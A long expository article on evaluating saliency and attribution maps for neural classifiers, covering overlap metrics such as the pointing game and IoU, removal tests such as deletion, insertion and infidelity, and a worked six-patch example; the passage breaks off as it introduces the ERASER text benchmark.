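# How saliency and attribution methods are evaluated, and what the benchmark metrics measure

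## What a saliency map claims and why it is hard to grade

A saliency map gives each part of a model's input a score meant to measure how much that part mattered to the model's output. For an image classifier, these parts, or features, are usually pixels or patches, and software draws the scores as a heatmap over the image. For a language model, the features are word tokens. An attribution method is the procedure that produces the map. Engineers use these maps to debug models, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that a map could show a doctor which part of a scan led to a network's recommendation. These uses depend on the map being right, and researchers still disagree about how to check that.

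### What goes in and what comes out

An attribution method takes a trained model, one input, and the output to explain, typically the score of a single class. It returns one number per feature. Many methods need a baseline, a neutral input such as an all-black image that stands for the absence of every feature. Sundararajan and colleagues define a map as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction, relative to that baseline.

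The simplest method is the gradient. In a linear model, the weight on each pixel measures its importance. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) extends this idea to deep networks by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel of an image. These derivatives are the weights of a linear approximation to the network around that image.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

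$$a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a way to make a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer of an image network, which outputs a stack of coarse grids (channels) that respond to different patterns. The method averages the gradient over each channel, sums the channels weighted by these averages, and keeps the positive part.

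Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. LIME, as Sun describes it in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), approximates the model's behaviour near one input with a simple, interpretable model. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when a feature switches from its baseline to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. A 100 by 100 image has 10,000 pixels and therefore 10,000! orders, so SHAP has to approximate this average.

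The word "saliency" has an older meaning in vision science, in which a saliency model predicts where people look. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) grade such models against eye-tracking data for 300 photographs, each viewed freely for two seconds by 39 observers. A saliency map here instead describes a dependence inside a model, which has no gaze. Teaching material still mixes the two meanings. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), for example, describes a pixel with a large gradient as one the network is "looking at".

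### Judging maps by eye

Researchers at first judged saliency maps by looking at them. Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their classifier responded to the object in a picture or to its surroundings by covering parts of three test images and measuring the effect. In one image, covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the prediction became "tennis ball", since the picture also contained a ball. In another, a picture of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel. They took the examples to show clearly that the model localizes objects. Their method is a real experiment, but three images are weak evidence about a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes. Simonyan and colleagues were more careful on this point and showed maps for randomly selected test images.

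Relying on a few example images as evidence remained common. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced a method for explaining a model. Of these papers, 58% applied a quantitative test, 22% ran a user study, and a third offered only anecdotal evidence, a share that fell over the period. User studies may be scarcer than this suggests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that about 0.7% of papers had evidence from a human evaluation. The figures probably differ in large part because Nauta and colleagues looked only at new methods from twelve leading conferences, while the later review covered the explainable-AI literature at large.

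One problem is that authors can cherry-pick heatmaps. A reader who sees four convincing ones cannot tell how many unconvincing ones the authors left out.

The other fault would survive even with random images. A map can look right without being right. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put the output of several attribution methods next to that of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in brightness and uses no model and no training data. The pictures looked strikingly alike. An edge detector's output cannot explain a classifier's prediction, yet it outlines the object, and an observer who expects the object to matter will see the expectation confirmed. (Adebayo and colleagues went on to devise randomization checks, which test whether a map depends on the trained model at all.)

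A correct heatmap can also look wrong. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlighted the snow and ignored the animal would be correct for that classifier, but it would look like a failure of the attribution method. As Nauta and colleagues point out, an unreasonable-looking explanation may come from an error in the model or in the method that explains it, and visual inspection cannot show which.

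Early papers passed over this problem, which is partly understandable. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect high-gradient pixels to fall on the object, and that is a reasonable guess about a good classifier. But a reader who grades the map by this expectation assumes that the classifier relies on the object, which is what the map was supposed to help determine.

### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

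Nobody has a true attribution map to compare a method's output with, whereas researchers who predict human gaze can compare their predictions with recorded eye movements. People cannot write down the correct attribution themselves either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that if people understood the model well enough to label its reasons, they would not need the explanation.

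The difficulty is partly mathematical. Wang and colleagues note that a map of $d$ features has $d$ unknown scores but the model gives only one prediction, so infinitely many maps sum to the right total. Someone has to define "contribution" before computing it, and reasonable definitions give different scores even when the model is completely transparent.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input. Along that line $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so only $x_1$ affects the output and the scores are $(1, 0)$. The Shapley value instead changes the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders. If $x_1$ is raised first, the output stays at 0 because $x_2$ is still 0, and $x_2$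 then gets all the credit. In the opposite order $x_1$ gets all the credit, so the average is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Both maps are defensible even though the model is fully known, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proposes axioms, properties that any acceptable map should have, and derives a method called Integrated Gradients from them. One axiom is sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in a single feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom. For example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$ rises until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ a score of 0, while Integrated Gradients gives it 1. Another axiom,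 completeness, requires the scores to sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

Axioms do rule out some maps. If a model's output never depends on a feature, any score other than zero for that feature is hard to defend. But axioms have not singled out one method for every purpose. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients, and proves uniqueness under several different sets of axioms within a restricted class of methods. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Such conflicts are common. Sarpong and Commey also cite a comparison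 of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order.

Attribution methods are hard to evaluate by experiment because a bad score may come from a fault in the model, a fault in the method, or an artefact of altering the input. Sundararajan and colleagues report that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish these causes.

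### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the confusion over what makes a saliency map good comes from using "good" for two qualities that Jacovi and Goldberg separate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. The snow heatmap is faithful but implausible to anyone who expects the animal to matter. The edge detector's outline is plausible but unfaithful.

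A plausible explanation can do harm if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

They also give a case where an unfaithful map is useful. A fictional system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it learn to distrust answers with odd-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. So better human performance does not establish faithfulness. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goals, as a separate quality.

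Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgements of explanation quality nor human-provided labels, because both reflect people's ideas of what the model should do. This rule leaves open what to measure instead. They concede that the field has no formal definition of faithfulness. They also expect any explanation to lose some information, since it approximates the process it describes, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

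### What a score can be about

A score computed from the heatmap for one chest X-ray might support a claim about that map. Averaged over thousands of X-rays, such scores might support a claim about the attribution method, for instance that Grad-CAM tends to give faithful maps for this classifier. Somebody might also read the score for one X-ray as a claim about the model, for instance that the classifier relied on the lung and ignored a label in the corner of the film.

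These claims need different evidence. A method that does well on average can still produce a wrong map for a particular patient, and a conclusion about the classifier is only as reliable as the map it is based on. Nauta and colleagues made part of this distinction when they excluded from their review the quantitative studies that use explanations to investigate a model, for example to see whether it is biased or right for the right reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness for a given model and task from faithfulness on a single input.

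Researchers have built their metrics on quite different ideas of what to check:

- Overlap scores compare a map with a human annotation, such as a box around the object, and reward maps that fall on the features people marked.
- In a removal test, researchers delete or restore features in the order the map ranks them and record how the model's output moves.
- Randomization checks scramble the model's weights or training labels, on the reasoning that a map of the model ought to change when the model does.
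- A known-answer test uses data or a model built so that the features that matter are known beforehand.
- Some researchers hand the maps to people and measure whether those people get better at a task.
- Others, including the makers of the Shared Interest metrics, turn the overlap score towards the model and read it as evidence of whether the model used the features a person would use.

### A six-patch example

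A toy case makes it possible to compare these ideas on the same numbers. An image consists of six patches. People have marked patches 1, 2 and 3 as the object; the rest is background. The model's score is

$$f = 0.1\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.7\,z_5$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing. With the whole image present the score is 1.0, and most of it comes from a background patch.

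| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | Patch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Contribution to the model's score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Map A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Map B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Map B is exactly correct for this model. Usually we couldn't establish that about a map, but we can here because the patches do not interact. Each adds its own fixed amount whatever else is present, so the ambiguity of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ cannot arise. The gradient with respect to the $z_i$, Integrated Gradients from an empty image, the Shapley value, and hiding one patch at a time all return Map B.

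Map A gives patch 3 a score of 0.2 although the model does not use that patch, ranks patch 1 above patch 2 although patch 2 contributes twice as much, and gives patch 5 a score of zero. It might come from a method that highlights objects regardless of what the model does. The scores in Map A and Map B both sum to 1.0, so a completeness check alone cannot distinguish them.

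## Scoring a map by its overlap with human annotations

Overlap scores are based on the assumption that a good map of an accurate classifier falls on the object. Under that assumption, Map A is the better of the two six-patch maps. Annotators usually mark the object with a bounding box or a segmentation mask (the object's exact silhouette).

### Why a good map should fall on the object

A network that recognizes sheep on roads, in barns and on hillsides can't depend much on grass for its accuracy. If it is right nearly every time, it probably relies mostly on the sheep, so a correct map should put most of its weight there. A single map that misses the sheep might reflect something odd about the network. But if a method misses the sheep in thousands of pictures, the method is more likely at fault, particularly when other methods find the sheep in the same pictures with the same network.

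The practical case for overlap scoring is at least as strong. PASCAL VOC and COCO, two photograph collections built for object-detection research, already include boxes or masks around the objects, so researchers don't need new annotations. Overlap scoring also leaves the input unchanged, which avoids the artefacts of altered images that worried Sundararajan and colleagues. Any method that outputs a heatmap can be scored against the same annotations. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) already called this kind of comparison a common approach.

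### The pointing game

The best-known overlap score uses only the highest point of the map. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it as the pointing game:

1. Take an image and a class of object that annotators marked in it, and compute the map for that class. The class comes from the annotation, so it doesn't matter whether the classifier would have predicted it.
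2. Find the pixel with the highest score.
3. Count a hit if that pixel lies on any marked object of the class or within 15 pixels of one, and a miss otherwise.
4. For each class, divide the hits by the hits plus misses. Then average over the classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Zhang and colleagues allow the 15-pixel margin because one of the methods they compared produces maps only 7 pixels across on the shorter side, which is too coarse to locate a peak precisely. They also report results on a difficult subset, since pointing at one large object is trivial. An image is in the subset if the marked objects of the class cover less than a quarter of its area and at least one other class is present.

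The same paper introduces Excitation Backprop, which sends a signal from the class score down through the network's positive weights. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class". On GoogLeNet, the contrastive maps hit 85.1% of the time on the VOC test images and 72.3% on the difficult ones, compared with 79.3% and 61.4% for the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to locate objects with a network trained only on image labels, and overlap is the right measure for that purpose. If the task is to find an elephant, a map that highlights the elephant is correct by definition. Using the same score to grade an explanation requires the further assumption that the network's decision was based on the elephant.

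### Scores that use more of the map

A single pixel says nothing about the rest of the map. The energy-based pointing game instead measures how much of the map's total score lies inside the annotation. For non-negative scores $a_i$ and an annotated set of features $H$, it is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions. It needs a threshold that turns the map into a set $S$ of kept features, for instance the top 10% or everything above some value. The score is then

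$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|S \cup H|}$$

which is 1 if the two sets coincide and 0 if they share nothing.

In weakly supervised localization, researchers use IoU to judge whether a network trained without object locations has found an object. They threshold the map, draw the tightest box around what remains, and usually count the box as correct if its IoU with the annotated box is at least 0.5. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They set the threshold at a multiple of the map's mean and used separate images to pick the best multiple for each method. The best multiple was 5 for the gradient and 0 for contrastive Excitation Backprop.

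The contrastive maps, which had won the pointing game, got 57.0% of the boxes wrong, compared with 41.6% for the gradient and 38.7% for the non-contrastive version of Excitation Backprop. Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive maps tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough to place a peak but not to draw a box. Neither result shows which map describes the network better. If a network recognizes elephants by the trunk, a correct map will cover only the trunk and fail the box test.

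The grid pointing game replaces the annotation with one cell of a mosaic of images, which makes it a known-answer test.

For text, annotators highlight the words that justify a label, and the researcher compares this set, $H$, with the set of words the map ranks highest, $S$. Precision is the share of words in $S$ that are also in $H$, and recall is the share of words in $H$ that are also in $S$. For images, Shared Interest calls these saliency coverage and ground truth coverage. The usual summary is their harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2|S \cap H| / (|S| + |H|)$. In text, the evidence for a label is often redundant. An annotator who wants to show that a film review is positive may highlight only "superb", while the model relies on "moving" two sentences later. "Moving" is also good evidence, but a map that correctly identifies it as the word the model used scores zero.

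### The wrong map wins

The six-patch example shows what these scores do when the model relies mostly on the background, in this case on patch 5.

| Score | Map A (wrong) | Map B (correct) | Average for a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | 1/2 |
| Energy inside the annotation | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| IoU, top two patches kept | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.28 |
| $F_1$, top two patches kept | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

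Map A scores better in every row, and Map B does no better than chance in any of them. IoU also depends a good deal on the threshold. Map A's IoU is 1/3 when only the top patch is kept and 1 when the top three are kept.

These scores correctly measure agreement with the annotators, who did not mark patch 5. If the model did rely on the object, say $f = 0.6\,z_1 + 0.3\,z_2 + 0.1\,z_3$, the correct map would get a perfect energy score. So would any other map that stays inside the first three patches, even one that ranks them in the wrong order.

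### What a random point scores

The chance that a random point hits the annotation equals the share of the image that the annotation covers. If the boxes fill 60% of the images on average, a method that ignores the model and picks points at random will score about 60%. A tolerance margin raises this score further.

Photographers also tend to put their subject in the middle. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on VOC and 42.6% on its difficult subset. On COCO, which has smaller objects and more crowded scenes, it scored 27.7% overall and 19.4% on the difficult subset.

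Some published scores are less impressive when compared with these baselines. Fong and colleagues tested eight attribution methods with the ResNet50 network. On VOC, the gradient method scored 72.3%, only slightly above the centre baseline's 69.6%. Deconvolution, an older relative of the gradient method, scored below the baseline at 68.6%. Grad-CAM beat the baseline by a wide margin on both datasets, scoring 90.4% on VOC and 57.3% on COCO, where the baseline scored 27.8%.

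A method can clearly beat the centre baseline even if its maps depend little on the class they are meant to explain. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compared each method's map for the class a network ranked most likely with its map for the class ranked least likely, which was normally absent from the picture. For Excitation Backprop, the correlation between the two was close to 1 at every layer of VGG16, yet the method scored 77.5% on VOC with that architecture. Presumably it finds whatever is prominent in the photograph, which in VOC is often the object in question. The contrastive version, whose maps do change with the class, scored 82.1%, and its lead grew from about 5 points to about 9 on the difficult images. The difficult subset is therefore better at exposing maps that depend little on the class, though it doesn't exclude them.

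### One test, many adjustments

The methods are also not all tested in quite the same way. Fong and colleagues' method produces nearly all-or-nothing masks, which have no peak to use as the point. They therefore summed masks of four sizes and blurred the result, using smaller masks for COCO because its objects are smaller. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient maps, which helped slightly, and used held-out images to choose which layer to take their own maps from. The choice of layer matters greatly for Grad-CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues found that on ResNet50 it scored below the centre baseline at most layers and did well only at the last convolutional layer.

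Adjustments like these can move a score more than a change of method does. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, optimized a series of growing masks that gradually replace an image with a neutral one. Their smoothing step tended to push the peak of the map to the edge of the picture. On 100 VOC images, one version scored 52.4%, compared with 71.4% for the centre of the image. They then multiplied the maps by a window that suppresses the borders, and the score rose to 76.4%. The window reflects the fact that photographs rarely have their subject at the edge, and contains no information about the classifier.

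Sagemüller and Verdier add that several researchers appear to have chosen their methods' settings by pointing-game score. High scores are then weaker evidence for those methods, since the settings were picked to produce them. A different metric might have led to different settings. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, changed the shape of the masks in RISE, a method that covers an image with many random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the masked image. The new shape gave a modest improvement throughout on a removal test, but improved the pointing-game score only when the covered areas were large.

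### Thirteen methods on eight architectures

Most of these results come from convolutional networks. Newer image models are often vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information across them through a mechanism called attention. In the August 2026 preprint *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained networks, one convolutional and the rest transformers or hybrids. They tested every network on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which have segmentation masks, and drew a box around each mask for the pointing game.

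The boxes cover 59% of the image on average, and a random point scored 0.61. Some of the pointing-game results:

| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | Swin-B (attention within windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
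| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods that could run on it scored at least 0.92, so the test barely separates them. On the transformers, the scores vary more and the methods rank differently. Integrated Gradients is hardly better than a random point on ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. Grad-CAM falls below a random point on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher-order derivatives, does so on ViT-B/16 as well. The rank correlation between two networks' orderings of the methods averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A good score on a ResNet is therefore fairly weak evidence that a method will do well on a transformer.

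Nishankar and colleagues also computed the energy-based score for six methods using the masks instead of the boxes. The masks cover 18% of the image on average, so roughly 70% of the boxed area was not part of the object. No method had more than 60% of its energy on the object. Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 1.00 to 0.51, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, tied with or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues therefore use the energy score as their main localization metric and keep the boxes for comparison with older work. That seems right for localization, though annotators who outline objects more precisely still know no more about the model.

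Grad-CAM's collapse on EfficientViT-B2 in the pointing game isn't enough to show whether the method or the network is responsible. Integrated Gradients and occlusion both land on the object about nine times in ten with the same network, so the network probably does use the object and Grad-CAM's map probably misrepresents this. Nishankar and colleagues give a mechanism consistent with this explanation. The network's final feature grid, from which Grad-CAM builds its map, is much flatter than Swin's, though they measured this on only 20 images. The networks also differ in both design and size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the benchmark used one standard layer per network for Grad-CAM without searching for a better one.

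### Chest X-rays

In medicine, localization is useful in itself because a doctor wants to know where the suspected disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) tested how well seven attribution methods do this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Radiologists outlined the abnormalities, and the researchers scored the maps by IoU and by hit rate, which is the same metric as the pointing game. Other radiologists did the same localization task to provide a human benchmark.

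Grad-CAM generally performed best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, and it localized better when the model's confidence was higher. The human benchmark improved on earlier practice by providing a realistic target for IoU. A score of 1 is unrealistic because two experts rarely draw the same outline.

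The study didn't distinguish maps that misrepresented the classifier from classifiers that used the wrong part of the film. Either fault makes the heatmap useless to a doctor who relies on it to locate disease, but someone checking whether Grad-CAM describes the classifier needs to know which fault occurred. Finding out whether a well-placed heatmap improves diagnosis takes a user study. The classifiers were convolutional networks, and rankings transferred poorly in the 2026 benchmark, so the order of the seven methods may not hold for medical transformers.

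### When a miss is the interesting result

Sagemüller and Verdier use the pointing game but also raise an objection to it. Maps that point outside the box are arguably the most insightful, because they indicate that the classifier is using something unexpected, such as the background. An overlap score counts these maps as failures. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human labels in faithfulness tests for the same reason.

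Among the typical failures of their method, Zhang and colleagues show a map for "sink" that highlights the faucet and a map for "skis" that highlights the ski poles. They explain that the two objects often occur together, so the network's attention goes to the wrong one. But if the network learned to recognize sinks by their faucets, the map is right and the pointing game counts a correct explanation as a miss. Zhang and colleagues interpret another of their maps in this way. It concentrates on the child when the label is "father", and they conclude that the network's concept of a father may depend on a child being present.

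Sagemüller and Verdier also give the defenders' reply that the high scores of existing methods indicate that classifiers rely to a significant degree on the real objects. A new method should then score about as high as the old ones, even if the top score doesn't identify the best explanation.

The reply is partly circular because it draws a conclusion about classifiers from maps whose correctness is in question, but I don't think the circularity refutes it.

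Overlap scores still provide some evidence about the network. On the difficult COCO images, where several kinds of object compete, pointing at the centre hits the requested object 19.5% of the time, while Grad-CAM with ResNet50 hits it 52.3% of the time. Grad-CAM doesn't use the annotations, so any information it gives about the object's location has to come from the network's response to the image. The network must therefore carry information about where that object is.

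Human annotations don't show how much a network's decision depends on the object. A network can detect the sheep and still base its decision mainly on the meadow, just as the six-patch model responds to patches 1 and 2 but gets most of its score from patch 5. Finding out whether the sink classifier relied on the faucet requires covering the faucet and checking whether the score for "sink" drops.

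## Scoring a map by removing inputs

If a map ranks the faucet first, covering the faucet should lower the score for "sink" more than covering any other part of the picture. Checking this is a small removal test, and a full one continues through the rest of the ranking. If the map is right, the output should fall fastest when the top-ranked features are removed first.

### Why ask the model and not a person

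Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, prefer to test the map on the model itself, because a correct map gets a lower overlap score when the model relies on the background. If a map highlights the road under a car, a removal test removes the road and checks whether the model's score for "car" falls. The test also needs no annotators, so it works on any image the model can classify.

Annotations can also be too coarse. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap that covers the whole digit would match a segmentation mask perfectly, but it wouldn't explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8 or 9. The horizontal bar in the middle and the missing stroke on the left are better evidence. An annotator who outlines the digit would leave out the missing stroke because that area is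 blank.

A saliency map can satisfy several of the proposed axioms and still be useless. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) give the example of a map with the same score for every pixel. They conclude that researchers have to test by experiment whether a map separates the features that matter from the ones that don't.

### Removing features in order

One of the earliest removal tests is pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for black-and-white images. It flips pixels to the opposite colour, starting with the pixel scored highest in the map, and tracks how the classifier's output changes. Colour pixels have no opposite, so Samek and colleagues extended the test by overwriting small regions with other values.

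They summarize the result as the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ removals, and $f$ the model's output for the class. Then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

where $L$ is the number of removals and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. If the most relevant features go first, a high AOPC is good, because the output fell early. The researcher can also remove the least relevant features first. A good map should then give a low AOPC, because the output should hold up until the end.

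Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods on three large sets of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network so that each layer's scores sum to the same total, did better than the gradient and deconvolution. Bach, who led the work that introduced this method, co-wrote the comparison.

The deletion and insertion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues are now the most familiar versions. Deletion works as follows:

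1. Compute the map for the class the model predicts, and record the probability of that class.
2. Set the highest-scored pixels that remain to a constant value, and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left.
4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve. Lower is better.

Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-scored first. A good map makes the probability rise quickly, so a larger area under the curve is better.

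The table shows the score of the six-patch model after each removal, with tied patches removed in numerical order.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (wrong) | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Map B (correct) | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Random order, on average | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.50 |

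The correct map now scores clearly better, and Map A does worse than a random order because it leaves the decisive patch 5 in place until the fifth removal. Map A scores patches 4, 5 and 6 all zero, so its mean can range from 0.47 to 0.67 depending on when patch 5 is removed. Insertion from an empty image gives 0.80 for Map B and 0.43 for Map A. In this model the insertion mean is always one minus the deletion mean, because the patches don't interact. This doesn't hold for real networks, where the two scores can rank the maps differently.

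### What the curves reward

Petsiuk and colleagues used both scores to test their own method, RISE, on ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

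RISE has the best score in every column. Petsiuk and colleagues are only partly right that the values are better for ResNet50, which they attribute to its being the better classifier. Its insertion scores are better, but all four methods have lower, and therefore better, deletion scores on VGG16. A network that loses confidence as soon as any part of the image is removed will produce low deletion scores whatever the map, so deletion scores are only useful for comparing maps of the same network.

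Deletion and insertion also test the network on different inputs, since deletion starts from the real image and insertion from an almost empty one. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on deletion, while more spread-out maps do better on insertion because they add useful secondary detail. RISE produces smooth maps and does particularly well on insertion.

*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that both scores depend largely on the first few steps. Both papers favor deletion because its early steps stay close to the image being explained. They also both introduce methods that score worse than RISE on insertion, so they benefit from this preference. The argument still seems right, since a map is supposed to explain the model's output for this image, and insertion's early steps use an almost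 blank one instead.

The insertion results in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* are a reason for caution too. Occlusion scored below a random baseline in three of four comparisons, for example 0.154 against 0.233. Occlusion measures the effect of hiding each region directly, so it would be surprising if its maps really were worse than noise. (What replaces the missing pixels can change these scores a good deal.)

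Researchers also differ on how many pixels to use when computing the curve. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies use every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them, so "deletion scores" from different papers can measure different quantities.

### Checking the size of each score

The curves depend only on how a map ranks the features. A map with scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 on patches 1, 2 and 5 would get the same deletion mean as Map B, although it makes the three patches look about equally important.

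Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a test that takes the sizes into account. It removes one feature at a time and puts it back before removing the next. If $R_i$ is the map's score for feature $i$ and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that feature, the drop in output is $\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. The faithfulness of the map is the Pearson correlation between the scores and the drops:

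$$F_x = \rho(R, \Delta)$$

In the six-patch example, each drop equals the patch's contribution, so Map B scores 1 and Map A scores −0.20. On real images, the test requires running the model once per feature. Tomsett and colleagues found that this took too much computation even for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so they estimated the correlation from 100 randomly chosen pixels.

Removing one feature at a time fails as a test when the model can rely on another feature instead. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone leaves the output unchanged, so both measured drops are zero, and a map that gives the two words equal credit isn't rewarded for it. A deletion curve works better here because it keeps removing words, and the output falls once both are gone.

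Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, generalizes the single-feature test to any kind of change. It draws a random perturbation $I$, subtracts it from the input, and asks whether the map predicts the size of the resulting drop:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I \left[ \left( \sum_i I_i\, a_i - \big( f(x) - f(x - I) \big) \right)^2 \right]$$

The first term is the drop the map predicts and the second is the actual drop, so a lower score is better. If $I$ removes one randomly chosen patch, Map B scores 0 and Map A scores 0.12. If $I$ can remove several patches at once, the test also covers combinations of patches, which the single-feature correlation does not measure.

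Unlike the correlation, infidelity depends on the overall scale of the map. Doubling every score in Map B leaves the order and the correlation perfect but raises the infidelity to 0.09. A map of all zeros also gets 0.09, which is better than Map A's score. Sensitivity to scale is appropriate if the scores are meant to be contributions, since those should predict the actual drop, but it is a fault if the heatmap is only meant to rank pixels, because its scale is then arbitrary.

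### Removing words from a text

For text classifiers, the standard tests come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. The researcher takes the words a map ranks highest as its rationale $r$, and runs the model without them and then with nothing else:

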